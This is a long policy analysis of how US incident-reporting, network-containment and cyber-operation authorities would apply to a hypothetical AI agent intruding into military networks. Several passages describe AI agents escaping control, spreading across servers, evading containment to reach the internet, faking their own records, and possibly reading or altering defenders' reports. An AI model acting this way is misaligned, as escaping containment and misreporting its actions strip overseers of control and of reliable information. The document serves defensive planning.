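Officials grade incidents on a scale from 0 to 5 that came with PPD-41. An incident becomes significant at Level 3. The wording below for Levels 0 to 2 comes from the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, and for Levels 4 and 5 mainly from the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) by CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency. The last column applies the scale to the invented intrusion.

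| Level | Meaning, shortened | The invented intrusion scores here if |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential | the sessions came from a test that someone had approved |
| 1, Low | Unlikely to affect national security | the agent opened only public files |
| 2, Medium | May affect national security | it copied files, and nobody yet knows what was in them |
| 3, High | Likely to do demonstrable harm | it copied flight schedules and working passwords |
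| 4, Severe | Likely to have a significant impact | it changed the schedules and troops in a crisis went without supplies |
| 5, Emergency | Imminent threat to lives, stable government or wide-scale infrastructure | it was altering data that aircraft in flight relied on |

At 8 a.m. the defenders know that data is going to a rented server abroad, but they may not know what the data is. Level 3 is a better choice than waiting at Level 2, as a cautious official would, because two contractors' logins open the scheduling system. Any passwords or flight plans on the server would be dangerous whether a spy put them there or a test agent did so by mistake.

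Ownership does affect the score, though. CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* lists three criteria behind the American scale: the incident's scope and impact, the actions observed so far, and the attacker's intended consequence. Nobody can assess the third for an agent that has strayed. Scorers might treat an unknown intention as harmless, which would lower the score of an intruder that no one can call off. It would be safer to consider what the agent could do next with the access it has.

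PPD-41 also lacks a standard method of ranking incidents, as *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, a 2019 University of Maryland policy brief, points out. For civilian agencies, CISA's guidelines leave the scoring to central analysts, who assess the attacker and the potential impact themselves. Neither PPD-41 nor its annex specifies who scores an incident on a military network, or how the manual's high, moderate and low impact ratings convert to levels on the national scale. A break-in can have a high impact on one air base's mission and still be Level 2 on the national scale.

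### The reporting rules of June 2026

NSPM-12 was supposed to give everyone who runs a national security system common reporting rules, because the White House wanted "government-wide awareness" of incidents. The National Manager had 60 days from 12 June 2026, until 11 August, to recommend reporting standards, including thresholds above which agencies must report. The Committee on National Security Systems then had 60 days to adopt them as it saw fit. Agencies have 60 days from the standards' release to rewrite their response plans. If everyone took the full time, the committee's deadline fell on 10 October and the agencies' deadline falls on 9 December.

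As of early December, neither the National Manager's recommendations nor the committee's new rules appear to be public. The committee may have adopted the rules without publishing them, since it distributes its guidance through a portal for the people who own and run these systems. Without seeing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether an AI agent that enters one unclassified system and takes nothing would meet them.

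Agencies will report to the National Manager or to the chief information officer for the military, the intelligence agencies or the civilian government. NSPM-12 does not require anyone to tell the National Security Council staff or the President, so PPD-41 still governs that step. The reform also depends on agencies knowing which of their systems are national security systems. This is not always obvious, so NSPM-12 requires each agency to keep an inventory, and it set up a working group to sort out the civilian agencies' lists.

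### Whether an intruding AI is an "AI incident"

A week before NSPM-12, the President signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on the use of AI in national security. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems". The definition includes technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks.

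This wording covers incidents in which an AI system malfunctions, leaks data or comes under attack. An agent that enters an ordinary database and steals from it does not meet this definition, because the agent is working properly and the data leaked from the database. A foreign state's agent, a company's escaped test agent and an uncontrolled agent would therefore all fall outside the definition unless they attacked one of the government's own AI models, which would then be the AI system under attack.

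The contractor's agent is a closer call. If it sent passwords to an outside website, someone could fairly describe that as data spilling from an AI system. The military's own agent is harder still, because an agent that breaks into more systems than anyone asked it to has not obviously suffered degraded performance. A lawyer could still argue that an agent which exceeds its orders has malfunctioned, since reliability elsewhere in NSPM-11 means performing "as required".

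For now the answer has little practical effect, because the published memorandum only defines the term and attaches no duty to it. A classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, may attach one. The White House also ordered a policy, due on the same date, with reporting requirements for AI in national security systems, but it concerns AI that the government itself uses.

An AI intruder therefore falls under ordinary cyber reporting. PPD-41 covers any event on a network that endangers computers or the information on them, regardless of who or what caused it. This is the better arrangement because a technician who had to prove that an AI was responsible would lose hours before making the first call. But the people who need to know that an AI is involved may never find out. The manual's report form has fields for the intruder's identity and objective, the country of origin and the tool used, but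 none for whether an AI agent is choosing the steps. A technician could mention it in the description, where a busy reader might miss it. A separate field would be easy to add and could prompt someone to call the AI companies.

When one of the military's own agents breaks into a military network, the staff who run it may record a malfunction while the network's defenders record an intrusion, and neither group may realise that both records describe the same event. Copying every report of a misbehaving agent to the defenders would solve this.

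### Where the report can fail

How quickly an intrusion is reported upward depends largely on the person who first judges its impact. If the technician at the air base had called the intrusion low-impact, she would have had four hours to alert the next level and 24 hours to enter it in the database. The agents at Hugging Face took over its servers in about half that time. OpenAI's staff had underrated the June alert in the same way.

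A supervisor is especially likely to underrate a contractor's stray agent, because they may see only an employee breaking a rule. Staff have to report that kind of event, Category 5, no higher than the service's cyber component, and they have 48 hours to enter it in the database. If an event is both rule-breaking and an intrusion, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to report it as an intrusion. But this requirement helps only if the supervisor accepts that an agent using a valid login is an intruder.

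Rating everything as high would overwhelm Cyber Command with alerts, and the longer deadlines exist partly to let analysts compare reports before sending them up. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the longer deadlines for minor events but drop them as soon as an intruder adapts within seconds or appears in several places at once.

Private companies may hold much of the evidence. The manual requires commands to write its procedures into their contracts, which covers the firms that work on military networks. An AI company whose test agent has strayed onto NIPRNet may have no such contract and may not know it has anything to report. PPD-41 adds another delay, because federal responders generally let a victim decide whether to notify other affected companies. This protects the victim's secrets, but it would have delayed the comparison of credentials that solved the Hugging Face case.

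The incident reporting rules for companies may change soon. Cairncross discussed possible revisions in March (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Combating Cybercrime*), but he has since left. CISA, the agency that normally helps companies after an attack, was also missing from the government's latest AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

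Secrecy slows the exchange further. Every report of an incident on SIPRNet is classified at least Secret, so an engineer at an AI company usually can't read it, even if it contains a server name she would recognise. Someone with the authority to release that name must do so first, preferably under rules agreed before the crisis. Incidents on top-secret networks are reported through a separate channel run by the intelligence agencies, whose response centre must pass them to Cyber Command. If one agent is on both NIPRNet and JWICS, the technicians on NIPRNet may never learn that it is also on JWICS. NSPM-12 also instructs agencies to protect intelligence sources and methods when carrying it out, which a reluctant agency could cite to justify withholding information.

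Finally, the intruder may be reading the reports. The manual requires staff to report over a different network from the one under attack, using SIPRNet or a secure phone if they have them. This works if the agent is confined to NIPRNet and everyone knows it. Early in an intrusion, staff may not know how far the agent has spread, and an agent that could read their messages would learn which accounts they were about to cancel. It might also change a report on its way up the chain of command, much as OpenAI's agents faked some of their own records.

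As the Pentagon merges its Secret-level networks into one, it will have fewer uncompromised networks to fall back on. Duty officers could phone instead, if the phones do not depend on the same network and the officers have the numbers on paper. Civilian departments, the military and the intelligence agencies also need a secure way to call one another. In June the White House gave the National Manager 90 days to recommend a policy for unclassified voice and video calls between them.

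## Containing the intrusion inside military networks

The commander of the air base where the hypothetical intrusion began can lock the contractor's account without asking the President. Containment means stopping an intruder from spreading through one's own networks, for example by cutting connections or cancelling credentials. The military owns or runs these systems, so shutting down a server is an internal decision, much like grounding one of its aircraft.

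### Authority given in advance

Cyber Command can issue binding orders to every part of the military's network, whichever service or agency runs it, under a permanent power called Directive Authority for Cyberspace Operations (DACO). According to *What Is DACO Anyway?* (2024), an article on the military's news service DVIDS, Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel created the power in 2014. Until then, each organisation had set its own priorities and done what it could with its own resources.

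The network-defence headquarters at Fort Meade and the armed services' cyber components hold the same power by delegation, meaning they have advance permission to take a defined kind of action without asking again. On paper, General Stanton can order every base to cancel a set of logins without first asking the Secretary. But the power covers only the military's own network. Shutting down the rented server abroad that is receiving the data would be an external cyber operation, which is a government action on computers the government does not own or operate. Other rules apply to those operations.

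Local commanders have authority of their own. Federal News Network's *Cyber Command's order creates 'inflection point' for DoDIN* describes a 2024 order that made commanders and directors responsible for defending the parts of the network they run, which together contain 3.5 million devices. DoD Cyber Defense Command's *About DCDC* counts 45 of these areas, covering the combatant commands, the services and the Pentagon's agencies. Each commander can act only within their own area, but the headquarters at Fort Meade can order all 45 to act together.

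Companies such as commercial cloud providers own some of the machines in military networks. *Cyber Incident Response* (2023), an instruction that applies across the Department of Defense, requires each organisation to state in its contracts what vendors must do during an incident. If a contract is vague, defenders may have to ask the company to disconnect a machine and wait while its lawyers read the request.

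### Four steps, from cheap to costly

No public document lists who is responsible for each containment step. The table applies the published roles to the invented intrusion, in which an AI agent is using two contractors' logins on machines that schedule supply flights.

| Step | Who may order it | Cost in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel credentials | The commander or director who runs the system; Fort Meade for the whole network | Two contractors stop work, as do any automatic jobs that run under their names |
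| Isolate machines | The same | Each affected base schedules flights on fewer machines |
| Cut links between networks | The local commander for links inside one area; Fort Meade for internet access points and shared links | Bases lose contact with outside suppliers, and some data stops reaching classified networks |
| Take the mission system offline | The commander who runs it, or Cyber Command; the Secretary if they disagree | Every base schedules flights by phone and on paper |

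Cancelling a login takes minutes but does not always end sessions that are already open. By then, the agent may also have found other logins, as an agent did at Hugging Face.

Isolating a machine means cutting its connections while leaving it switched on. Its memory holds evidence that is lost when the power goes off, including a list of the other computers it is connected to, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want responders to collect that evidence early. They also warn that the intruder may have altered the programs on an infected machine, so investigators should bring clean copies of their tools.

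The least disruptive way to cut the agent's link is to block its rented server at the points where military traffic meets the internet. Defenders at Fort Meade direct those points, as Stanton told the Senate, so they can block the server for every base at once. If the agent switches to another server, defenders could disconnect the affected bases from the internet entirely, or shut down the devices that pass data between NIPRNet and SIPRNet.

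Disconnecting a network completely from the internet is particularly effective against an AI agent whose model runs on a company's computers, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Each new command has to come from outside, so the agent can't choose its next step without a connection. Scripts it left behind would keep running but could not adapt. Disconnection would do much less against a model running inside the network, such as one of the commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks or an open-weight model that the intruder had copied onto a military server.

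Taking a whole system offline can hurt people who depend on it without owning it or realising that they depend on it. In Breaking Defense's *Who Commands In Cyberspace As New HQ Expands?* (2015), Major General Sarah Zabel, then vice director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, gave the example of missile defence. The units that fire interceptors rely on satellites, ships and radars that belong to other organisations. If defenders disconnect a ship's radar with the ship's agreement but without consulting the interceptor crew that relies on it, that crew may be unable to fire.

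Staff at the Fort Meade headquarters have been mapping the data paths that a particular mission, such as a call for artillery fire, needs. These maps are useful in a crisis only if someone has kept them current. The 2023 instruction also makes the headquarters responsible for working out how far an affected system depends on the rest of the military's network.

### When a commander needs the system

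Cyber Command might want to turn off a system while a combatant commander is using its flight schedules to evacuate Americans from a war zone. When a reporter put a similar case to Zabel in 2015, she replied, "Frankly, it's a question I have myself." Her simple answer was that the network defenders exist to support the combatant commander, so in a disagreement "he's the one who's going to win". She added that it gets more complicated when several things are happening in the world.

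Authority has become more complicated since Cyber Command, then part of another command, became a combatant command itself. General Rudd is now the equal of the commander running the evacuation. His directive authority is binding on matters of network defence, but it does not override other commanders' control of their own forces. An account on DVIDS describes the network-defence headquarters as simultaneously supporting other commands and receiving their support. Each commander could cite a favourable rule, and only the Secretary and the President outrank both.

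Zabel's answer works well if the commander who accepts a risk is also the one who suffers from it. With an intruder, others may suffer too, because an agent left in the evacuation's scheduling system can use it to reach bases on another continent. A sensible compromise is to keep the system running but disconnect it from everything the evacuation does not need. This would work for flight scheduling, which can run for a day on one region's data, but not for missile defence, which is useless without its distant sensors.

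If the compromise fails, the Secretary has to choose, and he should ask how many hours the commander needs and how far the agent could spread in that time. Until he decides, the system will probably stay on, because the people who operate it work for the commander who wants it on. Stanton may not push hard to shut it off. His refusal in September to accept any risk of an AI agent cutting off troops under fire suggests he would be slow to cut them off himself.

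### The two directives in NSPM-12

The White House memorandum of June 2026 sets out two further routes, both of which also cover civilian agencies. The National Manager can issue an emergency directive, a power that predates the memorandum, and the Committee on National Security Systems can issue a directive of its own. Either directive can require "any lawful action" in the operation of a system to protect it, which would include switching it off. Neither needs the President's signature. The powers the President cited for the memorandum include section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, which lets a President delegate functions to other officials.

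The committee faces a lower legal threshold than the National Manager because it can act on any known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The National Manager needs a substantial threat to national security systems, or intelligence that an adversary intends and is able to attack them. No adversary directs a stray agent, but several hundred sessions copying military data would surely count as a substantial threat. The National Manager is likely to be much faster, since he can act alone and the committee has four members.

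An emergency directive is awkward to use inside the military because Rudd would be directing people who outrank him. The directive goes to the head of an agency, which for a military system means the Secretary of War or the civilian head of one of the services. Rudd can get the same result with an ordinary Cyber Command order. The directive is therefore more useful if the agent has moved from NIPRNet to, for example, the State Department's classified network.

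A civilian department might be slow to comply. The memorandum expressly requires agencies to follow the committee's directives but doesn't explicitly require the same for the National Manager's, although the National Law Review interprets those as binding too. The White House budget office, not Rudd, oversees compliance by most civilian agencies.

The memorandum has no rule for conflicting orders. Rudd might order an embassy's classified system disconnected while the committee wants it kept running for an evacuation. The memorandum's last section forbids "implementation measures" that impede the activities of the Department of War or the intelligence agencies. A commander could cite that clause to keep an infected system on, because almost any shutdown would impede some of those activities. Rudd could reply that an intruder impedes the military more, or that the clause covers the new standards,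 not emergencies, and lawyers could argue over this for days. In practice, the Secretary would settle a dispute within the military, and the White House would settle one that involved a civilian department.

### Cutting off at once or watching first

Cancelling a login alerts the intruder, which may go quiet or move elsewhere if it has a second login. Defenders therefore sometimes watch an intruder first to find all its footholds and remove them together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that staff who restore a machine without learning how the intruder got in may leave it open to the same attack. If there might be a prosecution, the first people on the scene may have to leave the machine untouched until a trained analyst arrives. But a full analysis can take months, and the intruder can keep working while the defenders only watch.

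The published rules lean towards cutting the intruder off. Under the 2023 instruction, defenders weigh the likely theft or damage against the need to preserve evidence and keep services running. They also consider how long a measure will take and how well it will work. They identify the attacking machines after containment has stopped the spread. The federal playbook for civilian agencies is similar. According to SecurityWeek's summary, every agency must isolate affected systems and block access, while monitoring the intruder is left to advanced teams.

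Waiting to contain an intrusion is riskier when the intruder is an AI with many copies. Suppose the AI starts on 12 machines and doubles that number every half-hour. If defenders watch for two hours before acting, it will be on 192 machines. A human team that also started with 12 but doubled its total once a day would be on about 13.

Cutting off access piecemeal, such as by cancelling one login at a time, also works less well against many copies of an AI, because the remaining copies can learn from each cut how the defence works. OpenAI's agents, for example, kept running after the company took away their control of its software store, and three days later they were using another flaw in the store to reach the internet.

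It would be better for defenders to watch the agent for a short, fixed period, then remove every known foothold within the same minute. The agent's copies probably run the same model and borrow one another's methods, so watching a few of them for an hour may reveal what hundreds are doing. Defenders could also isolate most of the machines immediately, leaving the agent a handful with nothing valuable on them in a sealed part of the network. They should end the watch early if the agent starts to change data or approaches a classified system. People could not read several hundred sessions in an hour, so defenders would need AI to sort the records and perhaps to remove the footholds.

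### Buckshot Yankee

The military's hardest known containment job began in October 2008, when it found a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on its classified networks. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) describes the first sign as a mysterious signal from the worm, which was trying to contact its maker from deep inside the networks. According to CHDS, a homeland-security research centre, the worm arrived on a flash drive that someone in the Middle East had used to carry data from an unclassified network to a classified one.

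The Pentagon called its 2008 response Operation Buckshot Yankee. It banned external drives, a step that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cyber Menace* called drastic. The ban in effect cut a link between networks, because people had been carrying flash drives from one to another. Officials also briefed President George W. Bush, according to NDTV's *How spy used flash drive to infect US military computers*.

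Removing the worm then took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. The work was difficult partly because the military lacked basic information about its own computers. In Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*, General Kevin Chilton, who led Strategic Command when it was responsible for defending the networks, recalls asking how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, and getting no answer in over a month.

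The worm's origin was disputed. William Lynn, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, blamed a foreign intelligence agency, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources pointed to Russia, but the insiders in the Brookings article had doubts. The clean-up could go ahead anyway, because technicians remove a worm the same way whoever wrote it. The early steps against an AI agent are also the same whoever built it.

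The episode changed who commands network defence and was one reason the Pentagon set up Cyber Command in May 2010. Chilton's successor, General Robert Kehler, reviewed the arrangements in 2011 and judged that overseeing a collection of independent teams was ineffective. He wanted the power to direct all of them, and Hagel's 2014 order granted it. Rudd and Stanton can now tell every base to do the same thing on the same day.

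The 2008 worm could search for files, open backdoors and send data out, but it could not detect the clean-up and change its methods in response. An AI agent could do both. If the military needed 14 months to remove the worm, a few days is an optimistic estimate for removing an AI agent, even with better tools and a single commander.

### Old systems in 2026

The networks are also poorly maintained. In the September 2026 speech in which he reported a tenfold rise in zero-days, Stanton blamed three decades of postponed maintenance on the military's failure to treat its network as a weapon system, as it does a tank or a ship. He promised "no more" delay and said that staff must install security fixes and new operating systems when they come out, according to DefenseScoop. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which summarises a Washington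 Post article, describes systems that have gone nearly 30 years without major upgrades, but Stanton's quoted words support only the narrower claim that maintenance has been late for that long.

Other evidence supports his complaint. Raw Story also cites a 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors examined 24 Pentagon computing programmes and found that two had no strategy for cybersecurity risk and four had no plan for stronger defences. The sample is too small to show much about the network as a whole, but missing strategies are a basic failure.

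Poor upkeep makes containment harder because it can let the agent back in and force defenders to disconnect more of the network than they would like. Staff usually rebuild an infected machine from a standard set-up, and if that set-up lacks a security fix, the agent can break in again. An agent that combines minor flaws may have used several whose repair had been postponed, so fixing one of them is not enough. A "zero trust" design could let defenders shut out a single user or device, but the military has not finished installing it. In an older part of the network, the only reliable option may be to disconnect the whole base.

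Stanton suggested building "digital twins", working copies of a network that staff can use to forecast the effects of an AI agent's changes. Before ordering a shutdown on the real network, a commander could rehearse it on the same copy to find out which radios would go silent.

### When containment becomes the President's decision

No published rule lists which shutdowns need presidential approval. The military can lawfully shut down networks it owns, but some shutdowns would undo a decision the President has already made or harm people the military is not responsible for.

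If the President has ordered an airlift and the only way to stop the agent is to switch off the system that runs the airlift, the general who switches it off cancels the President's order. The Secretary could reasonably delay routine supply flights on his own authority, but he should call the President before halting an operation the President approved, unless the agent is about to do something worse, such as sending the aircraft false data. Disconnecting the sensors that warn of a missile attack is even more serious, because the President might then have to decide whether to retaliate without knowing whether missiles were coming.

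Some military systems also serve civilians. The Space Force runs the GPS satellites, and phone networks, banks and power companies use their signal to keep time. If defenders took the ground control system offline, the satellites would keep broadcasting, but their signal would slowly become less accurate. Cyber Command could order that shutdown because the system belongs to the military. The departments responsible for transport, energy and banking would have to deal with the results. None of them can overrule the Pentagon, so their objections would have to go through the Principals Committee to the President.

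Defenders can continue with less disruptive steps while they wait for the President's answer. They should also give him a deadline, because the agent will still be spreading. For GPS, a briefer might say that the signal would stay accurate enough for most users for several days without ground control, but that the agent could be able to send commands to the satellites by noon. The President could then approve shutting down ground control for a few hours with little harm to anyone.

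## Acting outside military networks: what needs the President's approval

Defenders at Fort Meade can block the rented server at the edge of the military's network, but they can't switch it off. A hosting company owns it, other customers may be using it, and it is in a foreign country, subject to that country's laws. An American officer who breaks into it could damage an innocent business, and the country's government could see the break-in as an attack. Network defenders know how a shutdown would affect the military, but they are poorly placed to judge how a foreign government would react, so that judgment belongs with more senior officials, and sometimes only with the President.

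The last full presidential policy on such operations that outsiders can read is the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, known as PPD-20. President Obama signed it in October 2012, and Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked it the next year. PPD-20 defines network defence as work that a network's owner does or agrees to, mainly to protect that network. Breaking into the rented server to delete the stolen flight schedules is a "cyber effects operation", because it destroys data on a computer outside the government's networks. The break-in would be unnecessary if the hosting company agreed to delete the files itself.

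Obama treated spying separately, letting intelligence agencies secretly enter a foreign computer to collect information under their existing procedures unless serious consequences were likely. The National Security Agency could therefore probably look inside a server abroad before anyone had decided whether to disable it. This would be a sensible first step, since the server may hold the agent's instructions or clues to its owner.

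### Obama's test of significant consequences

Under PPD-20, the President had to approve any cyber operation that was "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences". These included deaths, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or the American economy, and "significant responsive actions against the United States". The head of the department that wanted to carry out the operation judged whether such consequences were reasonably likely.

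So whether the Secretary had to ask the President depended partly on how he expected others to respond. Wiping one rented machine does little damage, but if the machine were in Russia and Moscow were likely to retaliate, the decision would be the President's. Russia might retaliate even if it had nothing to do with the agent. An uncontrolled agent might also respond, for example by copying itself to a hundred new machines when it lost one. The wording does not limit whose response counts, though Obama's staff were presumably thinking of governments.

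The President also had to approve operations of any size that were likely to have effects inside the United States. The United States had to obtain consent from any other country where it expected effects. Officials could act without that consent in a military action the President had already approved, or in self-defence if they notified the country afterwards. The President could also grant an exception on the advice of the Deputies Committee.

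If there was no time to reach the President, the Secretary could order an "emergency cyber action" on his own authority. He first had to conclude that it was necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent deaths or serious and lasting damage to, for example, the mission of US forces. He also had to find that network defence and law enforcement could not prevent this harm in time, and that the action was unlikely to have significant consequences. The action had to be non-lethal and no larger than necessary, and he had to report it to the President as soon as feasible.

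At 8 a.m. the hypothetical intrusion would probably fail this test, because copying flight schedules does not put lives in imminent danger and defenders can still try blocking the server. If by noon the agent was altering data that aircraft in flight relied on and kept getting around the blocks, the Secretary would have a much better case for acting without the President's approval. The Secretary would still need that approval to act against a machine whose loss was likely to provoke Russia, because Obama had delegated urgent operations only when they carried little risk of escalation.

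PPD-20 also required reasonable efforts to identify the adversary, the owner and location of the target, and anyone else the operation might affect. With an AI agent, identifying them could easily take longer than the operation. In the Hugging Face case, wiping the Modal customer's machine would have hurt a bystander and destroyed useful logs.

### Delegation since 2018

John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, wrote in his memoir that he found the approval process "frozen solid", according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. In August 2018, President Trump replaced PPD-20 with a memorandum called NSPM-13. Its text is still classified, so it is known only from officials' descriptions.

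Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in 2020 that NSPM-13 allowed the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary for time-sensitive operations. According to a Joint Staff account in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022), whoever received the delegation could settle approval and coordination questions that the National Security Council would otherwise have handled, but some decisions would always stay with the President. No official has published a list of those decisions.

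As Ney describes it, NSPM-13 lets the President delegate authority, but he still has to delegate a specific authority. At 8 a.m. the Secretary's lawyers would have to find an existing delegation that fits this target and effect. A reporting law gives some idea of what delegations contain. Since December 2019, the Secretary has had 15 days to notify the Armed Services committees in writing of any new cyber authority the President gives him. When he approves a plan for using it, he has 15 days to send them its objectives and a list of the countries where it applies. A delegation written for operations against Russian trolls would be a poor fit for an unidentified AI agent on a server in Frankfurt.

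The best-known use of NSPM-13 came in 2018, when Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election. Commanders knew who ran the target and had plenty of time to plan, but neither would be true if they discovered an AI agent overnight.

Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum, according to MeriTalk. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had pressed for its release, said after reading it that he was more confident the necessary checks existed. His opinion deserves some weight, because he had been sceptical and almost nobody outside the government has read the text.

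The Biden administration revised NSPM-13 in 2022. Lin cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon had been able to override the State Department's objections without giving reasons or telling the White House. Under the revision, it would have to give its reasons to both the State Department and the White House. That November, CyberScoop's unnamed sources said that the Pentagon had kept most of its authority, that the White House would receive plans well in advance, and that agencies could object through a "documented dispute resolution process". The revised memorandum was then on its way to Biden for signature, and the government has not released it.

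The current administration has been moving towards more offence. In December 2025 DiMolfetta's sources expected it to re-examine NSPM-13, and one of them described an intention to "take off the kid gloves" at agencies already legally allowed to hack. The national strategy of March 2026 included a warning that American responses would not stay within the "cyber realm", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. By September a Pentagon strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI was nearly ready, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

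No replacement for NSPM-13 appears to be public. In August 2026 the law firm Wiley was still comparing newer policy with it, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026). In December 2026 the Secretary most likely holds broad delegated powers, with limits that outsiders can't see. Congress has also made it harder to take powers away from Cyber Command by banning the use of Pentagon money to reduce its authorities, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. The ban mainly keeps one officer in charge of both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, but a lawyer might also cite it to argue against narrowing a delegation.

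### Statutes that name the enemy

A delegation of authority determines who inside the executive branch may decide. Congress has separately set out what the military may do in cyberspace, usually by naming an enemy.

The main exception is section 394 of title 10, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. Under it, the Secretary conducts cyber operations to defend the United States and its allies "when appropriately authorized", and that approval must still come from the President or through a delegation. Section 394 mentions malicious activity by a foreign power only as an example of what the military may respond to. It also provides for secret operations to defend the Pentagon's own networks against any kind of attacker, which would cover an uncontrolled agent.

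Section 394 also makes secret operations easier to approve by classing them as traditional military activities. Covert action normally needs a written finding from the President, but its definition excludes traditional military activities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains. A Secretary with the right delegation could therefore secretly disable a server abroad without a finding.

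| Law | Whom or what it applies to | If the agent belongs to no state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 394 | Threats to the country, its allies or the Pentagon's networks | Applies, but someone with authority must still approve the operation |
| Section 1642 of the 2019 defence act | Campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran | Does not apply, even if the server is in one of the four |
| Section 1511 of the 2023 defence act | Campaigns by any foreign power against the government or critical infrastructure | Probably does not apply |
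| 10 U.S.C. 395 | Sensitive operations against a country or foreign terrorist organisation | The duty to notify Congress within 48 hours may not apply |
| 10 U.S.C. 396 | Use of an approved cyber weapon against anyone | The duty to notify Congress within 48 hours applies |

Section 1642 covers what Congress calls "active defense". It applies if the National Command Authority, an older term for the President and the Secretary, determines that one of the four countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks on the American government or people. Cyber Command may then be allowed to take proportional action in foreign cyberspace to "disrupt, defeat, and deter" the attacks. In the invented briefing, analysts see a 40 per cent chance that any foreign state was directing the agent, so the President could hardly make that determination at 8 a.m. A single night's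 intrusion also may not count as a campaign unless it matches earlier ones.

Section 1642 authorizes action against four named countries, which could nudge officials toward blaming one of them. They can act without doing so, because Congress specified that the section does not limit the Secretary's other powers. If no one knows who owns the AI, section 394 is the safer legal basis, and the President would not have to accuse a government on weak evidence.

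The 2023 law covers any "foreign power", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* says includes governments, factions, terrorist groups, political organisations and entities that a government controls. The law would cover a foreign state's AI agent because the state is a foreign power, but it would not cover an agent that nobody directs or a private foreign company's stray agent. Congress can authorise action against groups other than states, as it did in the 2024 defence act for cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations, but it has passed no equivalent for AI.

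The duty to tell Congress has a similar gap. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to give the defence committees written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive operation. To count as sensitive, an operation must meet a test of risk, such as carrying a medium or high probability of political retaliation, and must also aim at "a foreign terrorist organization or a country". A German company's server running an agent that belongs to nobody is arguably neither. The Secretary can declare an operation sensitive for his own reasons, but that replaces only the test of risk, so the operation must still aim at a foreign terrorist organization or a country.

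Section 396 partly fills the gap, because it requires notice to Congress within 48 hours whenever the military uses an approved cyber weapon, whatever the target. But a team that logs in with a recovered password and deletes some files may not have used a weapon, so Congress might not hear of the operation until the Secretary's next quarterly briefing. It would be sensible for the Secretary to send the letter anyway, since his lawyers' reading of "a country" would be a weak defense if the operation went wrong.

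The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. Congress has made offensive cyber operations subject to the same rules as physical force, including that resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Deleting files remotely from Maryland would almost certainly not count as hostilities. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that even months of air strikes in Libya did not count, partly because American troops faced little danger. On that reasoning, the resolution would matter only if the crisis grew into a wider conflict.

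### Self-defence against an intruder with no state

American law may permit an operation that international law forbids. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an "armed attack" without specifying that the attacker must be a state. Since 2001 the United States has relied on this right to justify strikes on terrorist groups in countries it considers unwilling or unable to stop them. Many governments and scholars reject that argument. Applying it to an uncontrolled agent would extend it further, because a terrorist group consists of people who chose to attack.

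In the hypothetical case, the lack of an armed attack is a bigger obstacle to claiming self-defense than the lack of an attacker. Governments generally treat data theft as espionage, even when it infuriates them. If the agent brought down a transport aircraft by falsifying its data, most governments would accept that the harm was grave enough to count as an armed attack, and it would be strange if the victim lost the right to defend itself because nobody had ordered it.

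For lesser harm, a government can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's wrongdoing. If no state is responsible for the agent, there is no state to take them against, unless the host government knew about the server and let it run. The plea of necessity, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, may fit better because it doesn't require an attacker. It allows a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously harm the essential interests of others. But a state can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the danger, which could rule out the plea for the United States if the agent had escaped from Cyber Command.

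Governments also disagree about whether entering a computer abroad is unlawful. France holds that an intrusion into its systems can violate its sovereignty. Britain has denied that any specific rule forbids this, and Ney said in 2020 that the Pentagon saw no general prohibition in customary law. American lawyers might therefore approve a small operation without invoking self-defence, even if lawyers in the host country would call it illegal.

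### A server in Russia

Suppose the rented server is in St Petersburg. The Russian government may be directing the agent, a Russian criminal may have rented the machine, or an American company's stray agent may have picked it because it was cheap. Under PPD-20, acting against the server would have needed the President's approval because of the risk of retaliation. Since 2018 that has been less certain. The Secretary may already hold delegated authority for some operations against Russia, because Russia has been a target before. If so, he could have more freedom to act there than in Germany, although a mistake in Russia would be much more dangerous.

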